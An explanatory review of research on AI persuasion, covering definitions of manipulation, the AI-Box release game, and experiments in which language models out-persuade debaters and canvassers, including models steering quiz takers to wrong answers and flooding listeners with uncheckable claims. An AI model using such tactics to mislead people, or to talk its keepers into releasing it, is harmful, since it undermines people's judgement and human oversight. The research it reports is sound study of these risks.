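# AI persuasion and engagement-optimised technology: what the evidence shows about superhuman persuasion, recommendation feeds and compulsive phone checking

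## What persuasion is and what would make it superhuman

Digital technology can influence people by arguing with them or by holding their attention. A chatbot may change a voter's mind about immigration, for example, while a video app may keep someone scrolling past midnight. Research on this kind of influence has focused on whether artificial intelligence (AI) can persuade people better than other people can, how digital products hold attention, and why people check their phones compulsively, often against their own wishes.

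Most AI persuaders in recent research are large language models. These programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write and converse. A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react. A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action, so that the cue, such as a phone's buzz or a dull minute in a queue, starts the action without any decision.

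Persuasion needs a longer definition, because the claim that AI is now "superhuman" at it depends a good deal on what the word covers.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication that leaves them free to refuse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual textbook definition, in which persuasion is intentional, does not coerce, and works through symbols, typically language. The definition used here leaves out intention because software may influence people without anyone intending it to.

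Coercion takes away the freedom to refuse. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes it as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. Deception plants false beliefs in people, who remain free to refuse but decide on bad information.

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Writers disagree about whether it is a kind of persuasion or its opposite. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates the two because a persuader offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject, while a manipulator does not. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or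 misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

When reading experiments, it is safer to use "persuasion" in the broad sense that covers both sound arguments and tricks. Either could move a rating by ten points, so a "persuasive effect" in a published study is a measure of change, and it takes separate evidence to show how the change came about.

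Philosophers also disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden. This fits subliminal messages but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. In the second, manipulation is trickery, as when Iago feeds Othello false suspicions, but charm and emotional blackmail need no trick. In the third, manipulation is pressure short of coercion, which covers emotional blackmail but not misdirection. Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a cluster of features that a given case has to a greater or lesser degree. That seems about right for AI, where the disputed cases usually have only some of the features.

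### Three disputed cases

A chatbot that argues for a lower speed limit by quoting accurate accident figures, but never mentions longer journeys, can mislead through selection alone, without lies or threats. The philosopher Robert Noggle has argued that attention, like belief, can be faulty, as when a person gives too much of it to something that matters less to the choice at hand. Whether a one-sided argument misleads seems to depend on what the listener thinks the speaker is doing. Everybody in court knows that a barrister argues one side, but the same speech from a supposedly neutral adviser misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about exaggeration, which probably works best on someone who expects objective advice. One-sided truth is therefore persuasion so long as the listener knows that there is another side and can look for it. Persuasion can still do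 harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who, for good reasons, persuades another person to give a child a nutritious meal, when neither knows of the child's allergy.

A flood of facts is harder to classify. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes text conversations in which AI systems wrote 294 words per reply on average, with almost no delay, and made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a new claim arrived roughly every 23 seconds. A listener could in principle inspect each claim, but nobody could inspect them all at that pace. Consistent with this, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect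 one).

Giving people more claims than they can check can be manipulation on the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, which defines a manipulator as someone who does not care whether their method shows the target real reasons. A system that produces many claims because volume persuades, whether or not they are true, fits that description well. A dense lecture can also present claims faster than its audience can check them, but few people would call a good one manipulative, because it is accurate and the audience can check it later. "Reasons people can inspect" therefore has to mean reasons they have the time and means to inspect, or the phrase excludes very little.

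The third case is a friendly chatbot that truthfully recommends a mattress while the mattress maker secretly pays for the recommendation. The user can see that the chatbot is influencing them, but not why. Several philosophers treat a concealed purpose as the defining feature of manipulation, because people who misread a speaker's aim have no reason to be on guard. This definition fails for open nagging, but it covers the sponsored chatbot, whose recommendation would simply be an advertisement if the user knew who paid for it.

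The sponsor has an intention, but much software does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever raise some target, such as purchases or time on the platform. Such an algorithm could easily settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had picked them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation requires no intention, others that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and still others blame the designer for taking too little care. Defining manipulation by how the influence works avoids having to choose between these views, and it covers ranked feeds as well as chatbots. Lawmakers use their own definitions, which often require evidence of harm.

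### How researchers measure an effect

Hackenburg and colleagues, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, used the usual method in their experiments. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a persuader or a control chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the persuader group minus the average in the control group, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

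Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a later gap between them comes from the conversation. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may already be wavering, and without random assignment a researcher could mistake that for the chatbot's effect. The neutral chat is needed because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and because a pleasant fifteen minutes with a chatbot may by itself make them more agreeable.

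If the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. Simon illustrates a shift of that size with someone who walks into a bar mildly against beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. The effect is an average, so ten points may mean that everyone moved ten, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move. Researchers also use percentage points for shares of people, so a rise from 40% to 46% in the proportion who donate is an effect of 6 points. In a headline, this looks identical to a 6-point shift in average opinion, but the two are not interchangeable.

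Other studies use seven-point scales or count correct answers. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a ten-point effect equals 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4 standard deviations. But the same ten-point shift comes out as a larger effect in a group whose members mostly agree, because the standard deviation is smaller.

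People can change a rating without giving anything up, which is why some experiments measure behaviour. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation, so an effect of one percentage point meant one extra penny per person. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that we may learn little about ordinary donations from gifts of a fraction of a pound. Behaviour still needs its own test, because earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated.

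### Altman's prediction and the AI in the box

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted on social media that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Fox News noted at the time that he did not elaborate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reprints his post beside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk expects many people, perhaps including himself, to get "one-shotted" by super-persuasive machines. Altman's own concern seems to have shifted towards unintended persuasion. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

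The 2023 post claims that superhuman persuasion will come before general intelligence. It sets no threshold for "superhuman", so anyone judging when the claim came true has to supply one.

A far more demanding threshold, which predates today's chatbots, comes from the AI-Box Experiment, whose rules the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2002. The experiment grew out of an argument over a proposal to keep an advanced AI on sealed hardware, with a text channel to its programmers as its only link to the world, until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky argued that a mind much faster and better than a human one would make its keepers want to release it, and could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". When his opponents replied that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI himself.

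The rules mostly favour the keeper, who may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The keeper's only obligation is to keep talking for an agreed time, at least two hours in the early games. The person playing the AI wins only if the keeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. That player may not offer real money or make real threats, but may otherwise lie and manipulate freely, so the game tests influence in general, not just honest argument. Neither player may reveal afterwards what was said.

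Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, when the keepers stood to gain $10 and $20 by holding out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two, and then stopped playing.

Three releases in five games are thin evidence, especially since the transcripts are secret and the same person played the persuader each time. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". They do weaken the case for trusting a keeper's confidence, because at least two people who could not imagine giving in did so after a text-only conversation with a human. The larger claim, that a superior mind would succeed nearly every time, is an extrapolation from these results. No game has tested it, and the human persuader failed in two of the five.

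### Better than whom?

Superhuman persuasion, or super-persuasion, means persuasion clearly stronger than the best human persuaders achieve under comparable conditions. Much public discussion uses a lower standard, which has changed over time. In May 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the headline "Superpersuasion is here" in *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025). He was referring to an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat paid online workers at leading people towards right or wrong answers. Thirteen months later, he used the same word in the headline of *Import AI 462* when AI systems achieved something much harder, beating expert persuaders in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (Clark, 2026).

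Campaign advertising is another common yardstick. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This result matters to campaigns, but it is limited evidence about how the models compare with skilled human persuaders, because an advertisement has to work on millions of strangers who are barely paying attention and cannot respond to what they say.

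Comparisons with trained professionals and champions come closest to the definition. In contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems out-persuaded professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. These may not have been the best human persuaders. They were typing to strangers, and the researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. The researchers also point out that much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient.

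It is also hard to decide what counts as "comparable conditions". The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of some 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to roughly that length and pace, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. That result is the relevant one for whether AI argues better sentence for sentence. But no one who deploys a persuasive chatbot has any reason to slow it down, so the original, faster contest better shows what these systems can do to an audience. By that measure, the AI systems have met the definition for text conversations between strangers.

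They fall far short of the keeper's test. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, well above the 24% to 34% with human persuaders. But more than half of the opponents still did not support it after talking with one of the most effective persuaders ever measured, even though changing sides on these policy questions had no consequences for them.

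### Better at what?

All of these comparisons concern the effect of one conversation, but influence on a society also depends on how many conversations take place. Roughly, the total shift is the number of people reached, times the average effect on each, times the share of the effect that lasts. Suppose a chatbot moves 2,000 people by 10 points each, and an advertisement moves a million viewers by a tenth of a point each. The chatbot produces 20,000 person-points of change, while the advertisement produces 100,000, five times as much, despite its weaker effect on each person. A system can therefore be superhuman in conversation and unimportant in an election, and Tadepalli argues that something like this describes AI persuasion so far.

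Language models can write text for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to get voters to read it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. It puts the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods. That is a saving of about a quarter to a half, much less than the near-zero cost of the text would suggest.

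When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the attitudes of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger than the humans', but it was about one-seventh of its original size.

The ability to persuade people of falsehoods is another separate ability, and the most worrying one, because a persuader that wins only when the facts are on its side is much less dangerous than one that wins regardless. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to give the persuader both true and false conclusions to defend. In an experiment of this kind that Clark described in 2025, the model beat its human rivals with both. Experiments that use political proposals test this less directly, because a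 proposal to raise a tax is neither true nor false, and researchers have to check the individual claims made for it.

### Forethought's scale

In October 2026, Linch proposed a four-tier scale of persuasion, which he calls crude, for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The lowest tier is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the peak human level, with examples including Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. The top tier is "genuinely superhuman" persuasion, which a system reaches by being meaningfully better than the peak human level in several important dimensions.

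Linch places current AI between the median human and the median professional, which looks odd for systems that have beaten world champions. Part of the explanation is that he gives more weight to the modest effects seen outside the laboratory than to experiments. The other part is his broad definition of persuasion as a loose set of abilities for getting people to do what one wants, including deception, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. This breadth suits his concern with catastrophic uses of AI but makes the scale hard to apply. No single person is at the peak of all these skills, so the top tiers compare one system with many specialists, and Linch gives no method for combining the skills into one rating. A model could also win every text debate on policy and stay in the lower half of the scale, because a fourteen-minute chat with a stranger does not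 test whether it can found a movement or maintain a friendship.

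## Contests between AI and human persuaders

Researchers were comparing machines with human persuaders before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and at first the machines did no better than the humans. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, a debating system that Noam Slonim and colleagues described in 2021 could not match professional debaters. In 2023 Huang and Wang published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered 121 experiments and 53,977 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI was about as good as people at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing intentions. Given the date, few of the AI agents in those experiments can have been modern language models.

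### Parity among the early language models

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison for language models alone. Their search, which ended in May 2025, found 112 papers, but only seven compared models with humans strictly enough to qualify. Those seven studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. On average, models and humans differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

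The average was zero mostly because each side won some contests and lost others, rather than because they always tied. Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between the 12 estimates. The estimates also came from an odd mix of studies. Five tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which already looked dated in 2025, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. Nearly half of the participants came from one paper that compared a Claude chatbot with political advertising.

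Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, format and topic together accounted for most of the differences between studies, although none had a significant effect by itself. Tadepalli thinks this explains why newer models have outperformed human persuaders in live conversation. That may well be right, but three factors can easily fit twelve data points by chance. The meta-analysis is better read as a record of what older models could do.

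### What GPT-4's 64.4% measures

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had participants debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of the participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

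Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose half of the people who debate a human end up above some point on the agreement scale. The odds are then 1 to 1, and raising them by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, a probability of about 64%. If only 10% would have ended up above that point, the same rise in the odds raises the share to about 17%. The probability rises by less than 81% in both cases, although the result is often retold as the model making people "81% more likely" to agree.

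The 64.4% is the same finding in another form, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 0.644. It means that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. It is not the share of people who changed their minds, or the share of all debates that GPT-4 won. An earlier preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the increase in odds as 81.7% rather than 81.2%, so both figures are in circulation.

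The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 26% to 161%. Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage over people was 21.9%, which could easily be chance, so this is another parity result for the plain model. The benefit of the personal information is now in doubt too. The original paper reported that GPT-4 with the information significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* in September 2026 attributing that result to a calculation error. The corrected difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

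### Steering quiz takers to right and wrong answers

Jack Clark's first "superpersuasion" headline was based on an experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, and the others chatted during it with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software secretly told the persuader to push either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

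Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Some would have chosen that answer anyway, so the change in their accuracy is a better measure of persuasion. Claude changed accuracy more than the humans did, in both directions. People working alone got 70.2% of questions right. When the persuader argued for the correct answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human.

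The human persuaders were not especially strong. They were online workers who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as people overall, with no significant lead, though it was still better at pushing wrong answers. That comparison reused the human results from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

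Claude's lead also shrank over the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had rejected one such argument and stayed confident of the right answer, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The human persuaders' success rate hardly changed after they had been caught. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that experiments limited to one conversation may miss how people learn to distrust a persuader.

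### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

None of this showed how AI would compare with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 participants over 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the researchers have since revised it and added a follow-up survey.

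The first three experiments used the 0 to 100 ratings, random assignment and neutral control chat described earlier. The conversations covered ten British policy proposals, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the researchers' earlier experiments.

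The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary online workers. To find better ones, the researchers ran a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 workers tried to persuade other participants. They invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part. The third group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had nearly nine years' experience on average and voted on which proposals everyone would argue about. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations.

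| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

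The best four persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of between £250 and £1,000, and the top tenth of the random laypeople won £10 each. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI's, so anyone who matched the AI would have earned £15. The average bonus was about £8.50.

Choosing human persuaders by tournament raised their effect from 4.7 points to 7.2. World-class debating experience and a day of research added only about one more point, and experience of thousands of conversations with potential donors added no visible benefit. The experts' skills may not carry over well to typed chat, or it may be hard for anyone to do much better than a talented amateur in that format. In the same analysis, the AI moved people by nearly 13 points, and it was ahead on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

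The AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. It was 8.7 points for participants a quarter of the way up the range of initial attitudes and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up. Part of this difference is probably arithmetic, since someone who starts at 85 out of 100 has only 15 points left to move. The larger lead among opponents still matters, because they are the people a persuader most needs to reach.

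### Coaching, and the search for an exception

Chess and Go players have improved by studying the machines that beat them, so the debaters might improve by studying the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view. It also showed them what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

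After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which may have been chance. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when compared within each experiment (the 4.6 in the table pools several experiments). The debaters' improvement accounts for only about half of that drop, and the rest seems to come from the AI doing slightly worse the second time. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

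The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, because averages can hide exceptional individuals. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters counted twice. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

The individual scores behind that result are noisy, because each debater held only 18 to 25 conversations and each random layperson about eight. The researchers therefore used a standard method that pulls noisy scores towards the group's average. This guards against mistaking luck for talent, but it also makes a real outlier harder to see. When they repeated the analysis without the adjustment, three estimates were above the AI by more than the usual margin of error. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, luck alone would have produced around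 16 such estimates. So there is no sign of a human who reliably beats these systems by text. The results don't settle whether such a person exists outside the sample of 275, and twenty conversations would hardly be enough to identify one.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers used text conversations to raise money for the same charity from participants who each had a £1 bonus to keep or donate. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. It had been the most consistent performer in the earlier experiments.

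Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but most of Claude's advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings count against the expectation that human warmth would make up the difference, although people who have just given money may think well of whoever asked them for it.

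The canvassers were at a disadvantage over text because they usually talk to people in person, where a smile and a uniform help. The comparison shows that a charity would do better using Claude than a professional fundraiser for text conversations, but not which would do better in person.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted all participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals they had discussed. By then the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4. The AI's lead of 1.5 points was small but statistically clear. The follow-up was not preregistered, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those who don't. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates in the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained when they checked for selective dropout.

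The AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the humans about 5%. With numbers this small, the safest reading is that the AI's influence faded no faster than the humans' and that both mostly disappeared. One might have expected the AI's to fade faster, because psychologists have found that opinions tend to last longer when people think an argument through, and a rapid stream of long messages leaves little time for that.

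The researchers gave participants in the charity experiment another £1 about four and a half months later and could not detect any lasting effect on donations from the earlier conversation, whether it had been with an AI or a human. This may not matter to a charity that collects the money on the day, but it would matter to a campaign that talks to voters months before an election.

### Campaign advertisements and elections

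Advertisements are easier for AI to beat than debaters are, but they are what campaigns buy. Of the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, only the first, with 12,988 people, included an advertisement. One group watched a 30 to 60 second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Another group discussed the same idea with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

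In a second comparison, on opposing a rise in the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their own earlier study. The advertisement had moved 9.7% of people in that study, but the figure dropped to 5.9% after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots moved 13.6%. The chatbots were more persuasive either way, but their lead is 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it, so about half of the larger lead depends on the adjustment.

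The immigration result is sounder, and it differs from that earlier study, in which the same group found no clear difference between an older Claude model and advertisements. But a typical conversation lasted seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times what fits into a one-minute video, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come simply from holding people's attention for longer. The second experiment tested newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not compare them with advertisements. When the models in that experiment argued against participants' existing views, they moved between 12% (Grok 4) and 19% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of participants.

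Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. However, the experiments included no human persuader or advertisement, so this comparison relies on figures from other studies. Chen and colleagues point out that such comparisons are unreliable because the participants and settings differ.

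The journal also published the referees' reports on an earlier draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee describes the effects in the US as shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about a third of which remained after a month. Another makes the good objection that a committed supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, so the number of people who crossed the midpoint matters more. The same method had much more effect on a less partisan question. Support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics who talked to an AI that argued for it, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

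These results give context for the 13-point effect in the British experiments, because measured persuasiveness depends heavily on the topic. Most people have thought little about any given policy proposal, so a well-informed stranger can change their views a lot, whereas almost every American voter in 2024 already had an opinion of Donald Trump. Experimenters tend to choose topics on which opinions have room to move.

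### From agreeing to signing

Giving an opinion on a rating scale takes less effort than acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants first talked to an AI for about seven minutes. To sign, they then had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

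In the first experiment, the AI conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, which used new participants and new strategies, it raised signing by 19.7 points. People also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. No human persuaders took part, so the study doesn't show whether the AI's lead over humans extends to petitions. The researchers also reviewed other petition experiments and found that their own effects matched or exceeded many from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though those studies vary a great deal.

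More surprisingly, changing minds and prompting action did not go together. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and those that most increased support for a petition were no better than the rest at getting signatures. The correlation was 0.05, and a second comparison, of eight persuasion strategies, gave 0.18. With only 15 and eight data points, a moderate correlation could go unnoticed, so "uncorrelated" is a bit strong. But the result for one strategy fits the pattern. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best for signatures, at 23.7 points.

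Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the AI was persuading people who did not yet support the cause and mobilising those who already did. Attitudes moved mostly in the first group, while signing rose mostly in the second. If so, ranking models by their effect on opinions may not predict much about which would be best at getting supporters to act. The distinction also helps to explain why the charity experiment used a different prompt from the policy debates.

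### Paid strangers, typing, for small stakes

Critics of these experiments usually object first that the participants were paid volunteers. People paid to chat will read what their partner writes, which a voter glancing at a phone may not. Payment inflates the effect of both AI and human persuaders, so by itself it cannot explain why one beat the other. It could still favour the AI, because an unpaid reader might give up on a reply of nearly 300 words sooner than on a human's two or three sentences. In the experiments' defence, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had the same lead in participants' first sessions, before they had any practice at the task.

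Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. This is unlikely to fully explain the effects, because they were still measurable after five to ten months and few people would keep pretending for that long. It also doesn't explain why participants would oblige the AI more than the human persuaders.

The restriction to text is a more serious problem for the contest itself. People type more slowly than they talk, and the chat software slowed human persuaders further by preventing them from pasting in prepared passages or starting their next message while their partner was still writing. The researchers banned pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side, but a real campaign worker would have a file of ready answers. Speech would also remove much of the AI's speed advantage, since nobody can listen to 300 words in a second. However, Hackenburg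 and colleagues cite two large studies that give little support to the idea that hearing and seeing a speaker makes persuasion much more effective. In one, video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and in the other, high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared a human speaker with an AI.

Participants in the British contests also did not know when they were talking to a machine. Knowing might have made them warier, but the evidence so far suggests that it matters less than one would expect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) showed people AI-written policy messages with different labels. Almost everyone believed the label, yet messages labelled as AI-written moved opinions about as far as those labelled as human-written. Participants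 in the election experiments also shifted their views, even though they knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Nobody in these experiments knew their persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that relationships can make messages unusually effective and that the AI they tested might not be more persuasive than a friend. This looks like the largest gap in the evidence, and experimenters can't easily fill it, even by paying people £140 an hour.

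The stakes in these experiments were also low. The £1 that participants gave away was money the researchers had just given them, and signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email. Both are real actions, and signing publicly links a person's name to a cause. But no experiment has yet compared AI with skilled human persuaders on much bigger decisions, such as changing one's vote, setting up a monthly donation or agreeing to a vaccination.

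## Why AI persuades: information, accuracy, training and personal data

An AI might be more persuasive than a human because it supplies more information, because of how its developers trained it, because it has personal data about the listener, or because people respond differently to a machine. The reason affects who gains from the technology, since anyone can tell a chatbot to use more facts, but only a few companies can train the largest models or hold detailed records on millions of people.

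### The volume of information

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much volume matters by holding the AI to a debater's length and pace. It then averaged 55 words per reply instead of 294 and took 92 seconds over each one. These limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive and cut its lead over coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

The slower conversations had about as many turns as the fast ones, so the limit did not work by cutting them short. Participants rated the slower AI nearly 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood were only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found the slower AI more human-like. The limit therefore seems to have mainly reduced how much information the AI conveyed.

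The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of AI and human persuaders in the first two experiments, groups that made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. A line fitted to the claim counts accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups (R² = 0.89).

But this is a correlation between 13 averages. Anything that rises and falls with the number of claims, such as message length or the persuader's knowledge, could produce a similar figure. The slowed-down AI is better evidence because software assigned participants to it at random. But the limit changed the length and speed of messages as well as the number of claims, and it gave participants a minute and a half between replies to think of objections. The result shows that the AI's lead depends on how much text it delivers in a given time, but it can't separate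 the effect of the number of claims from the effects of these other changes.

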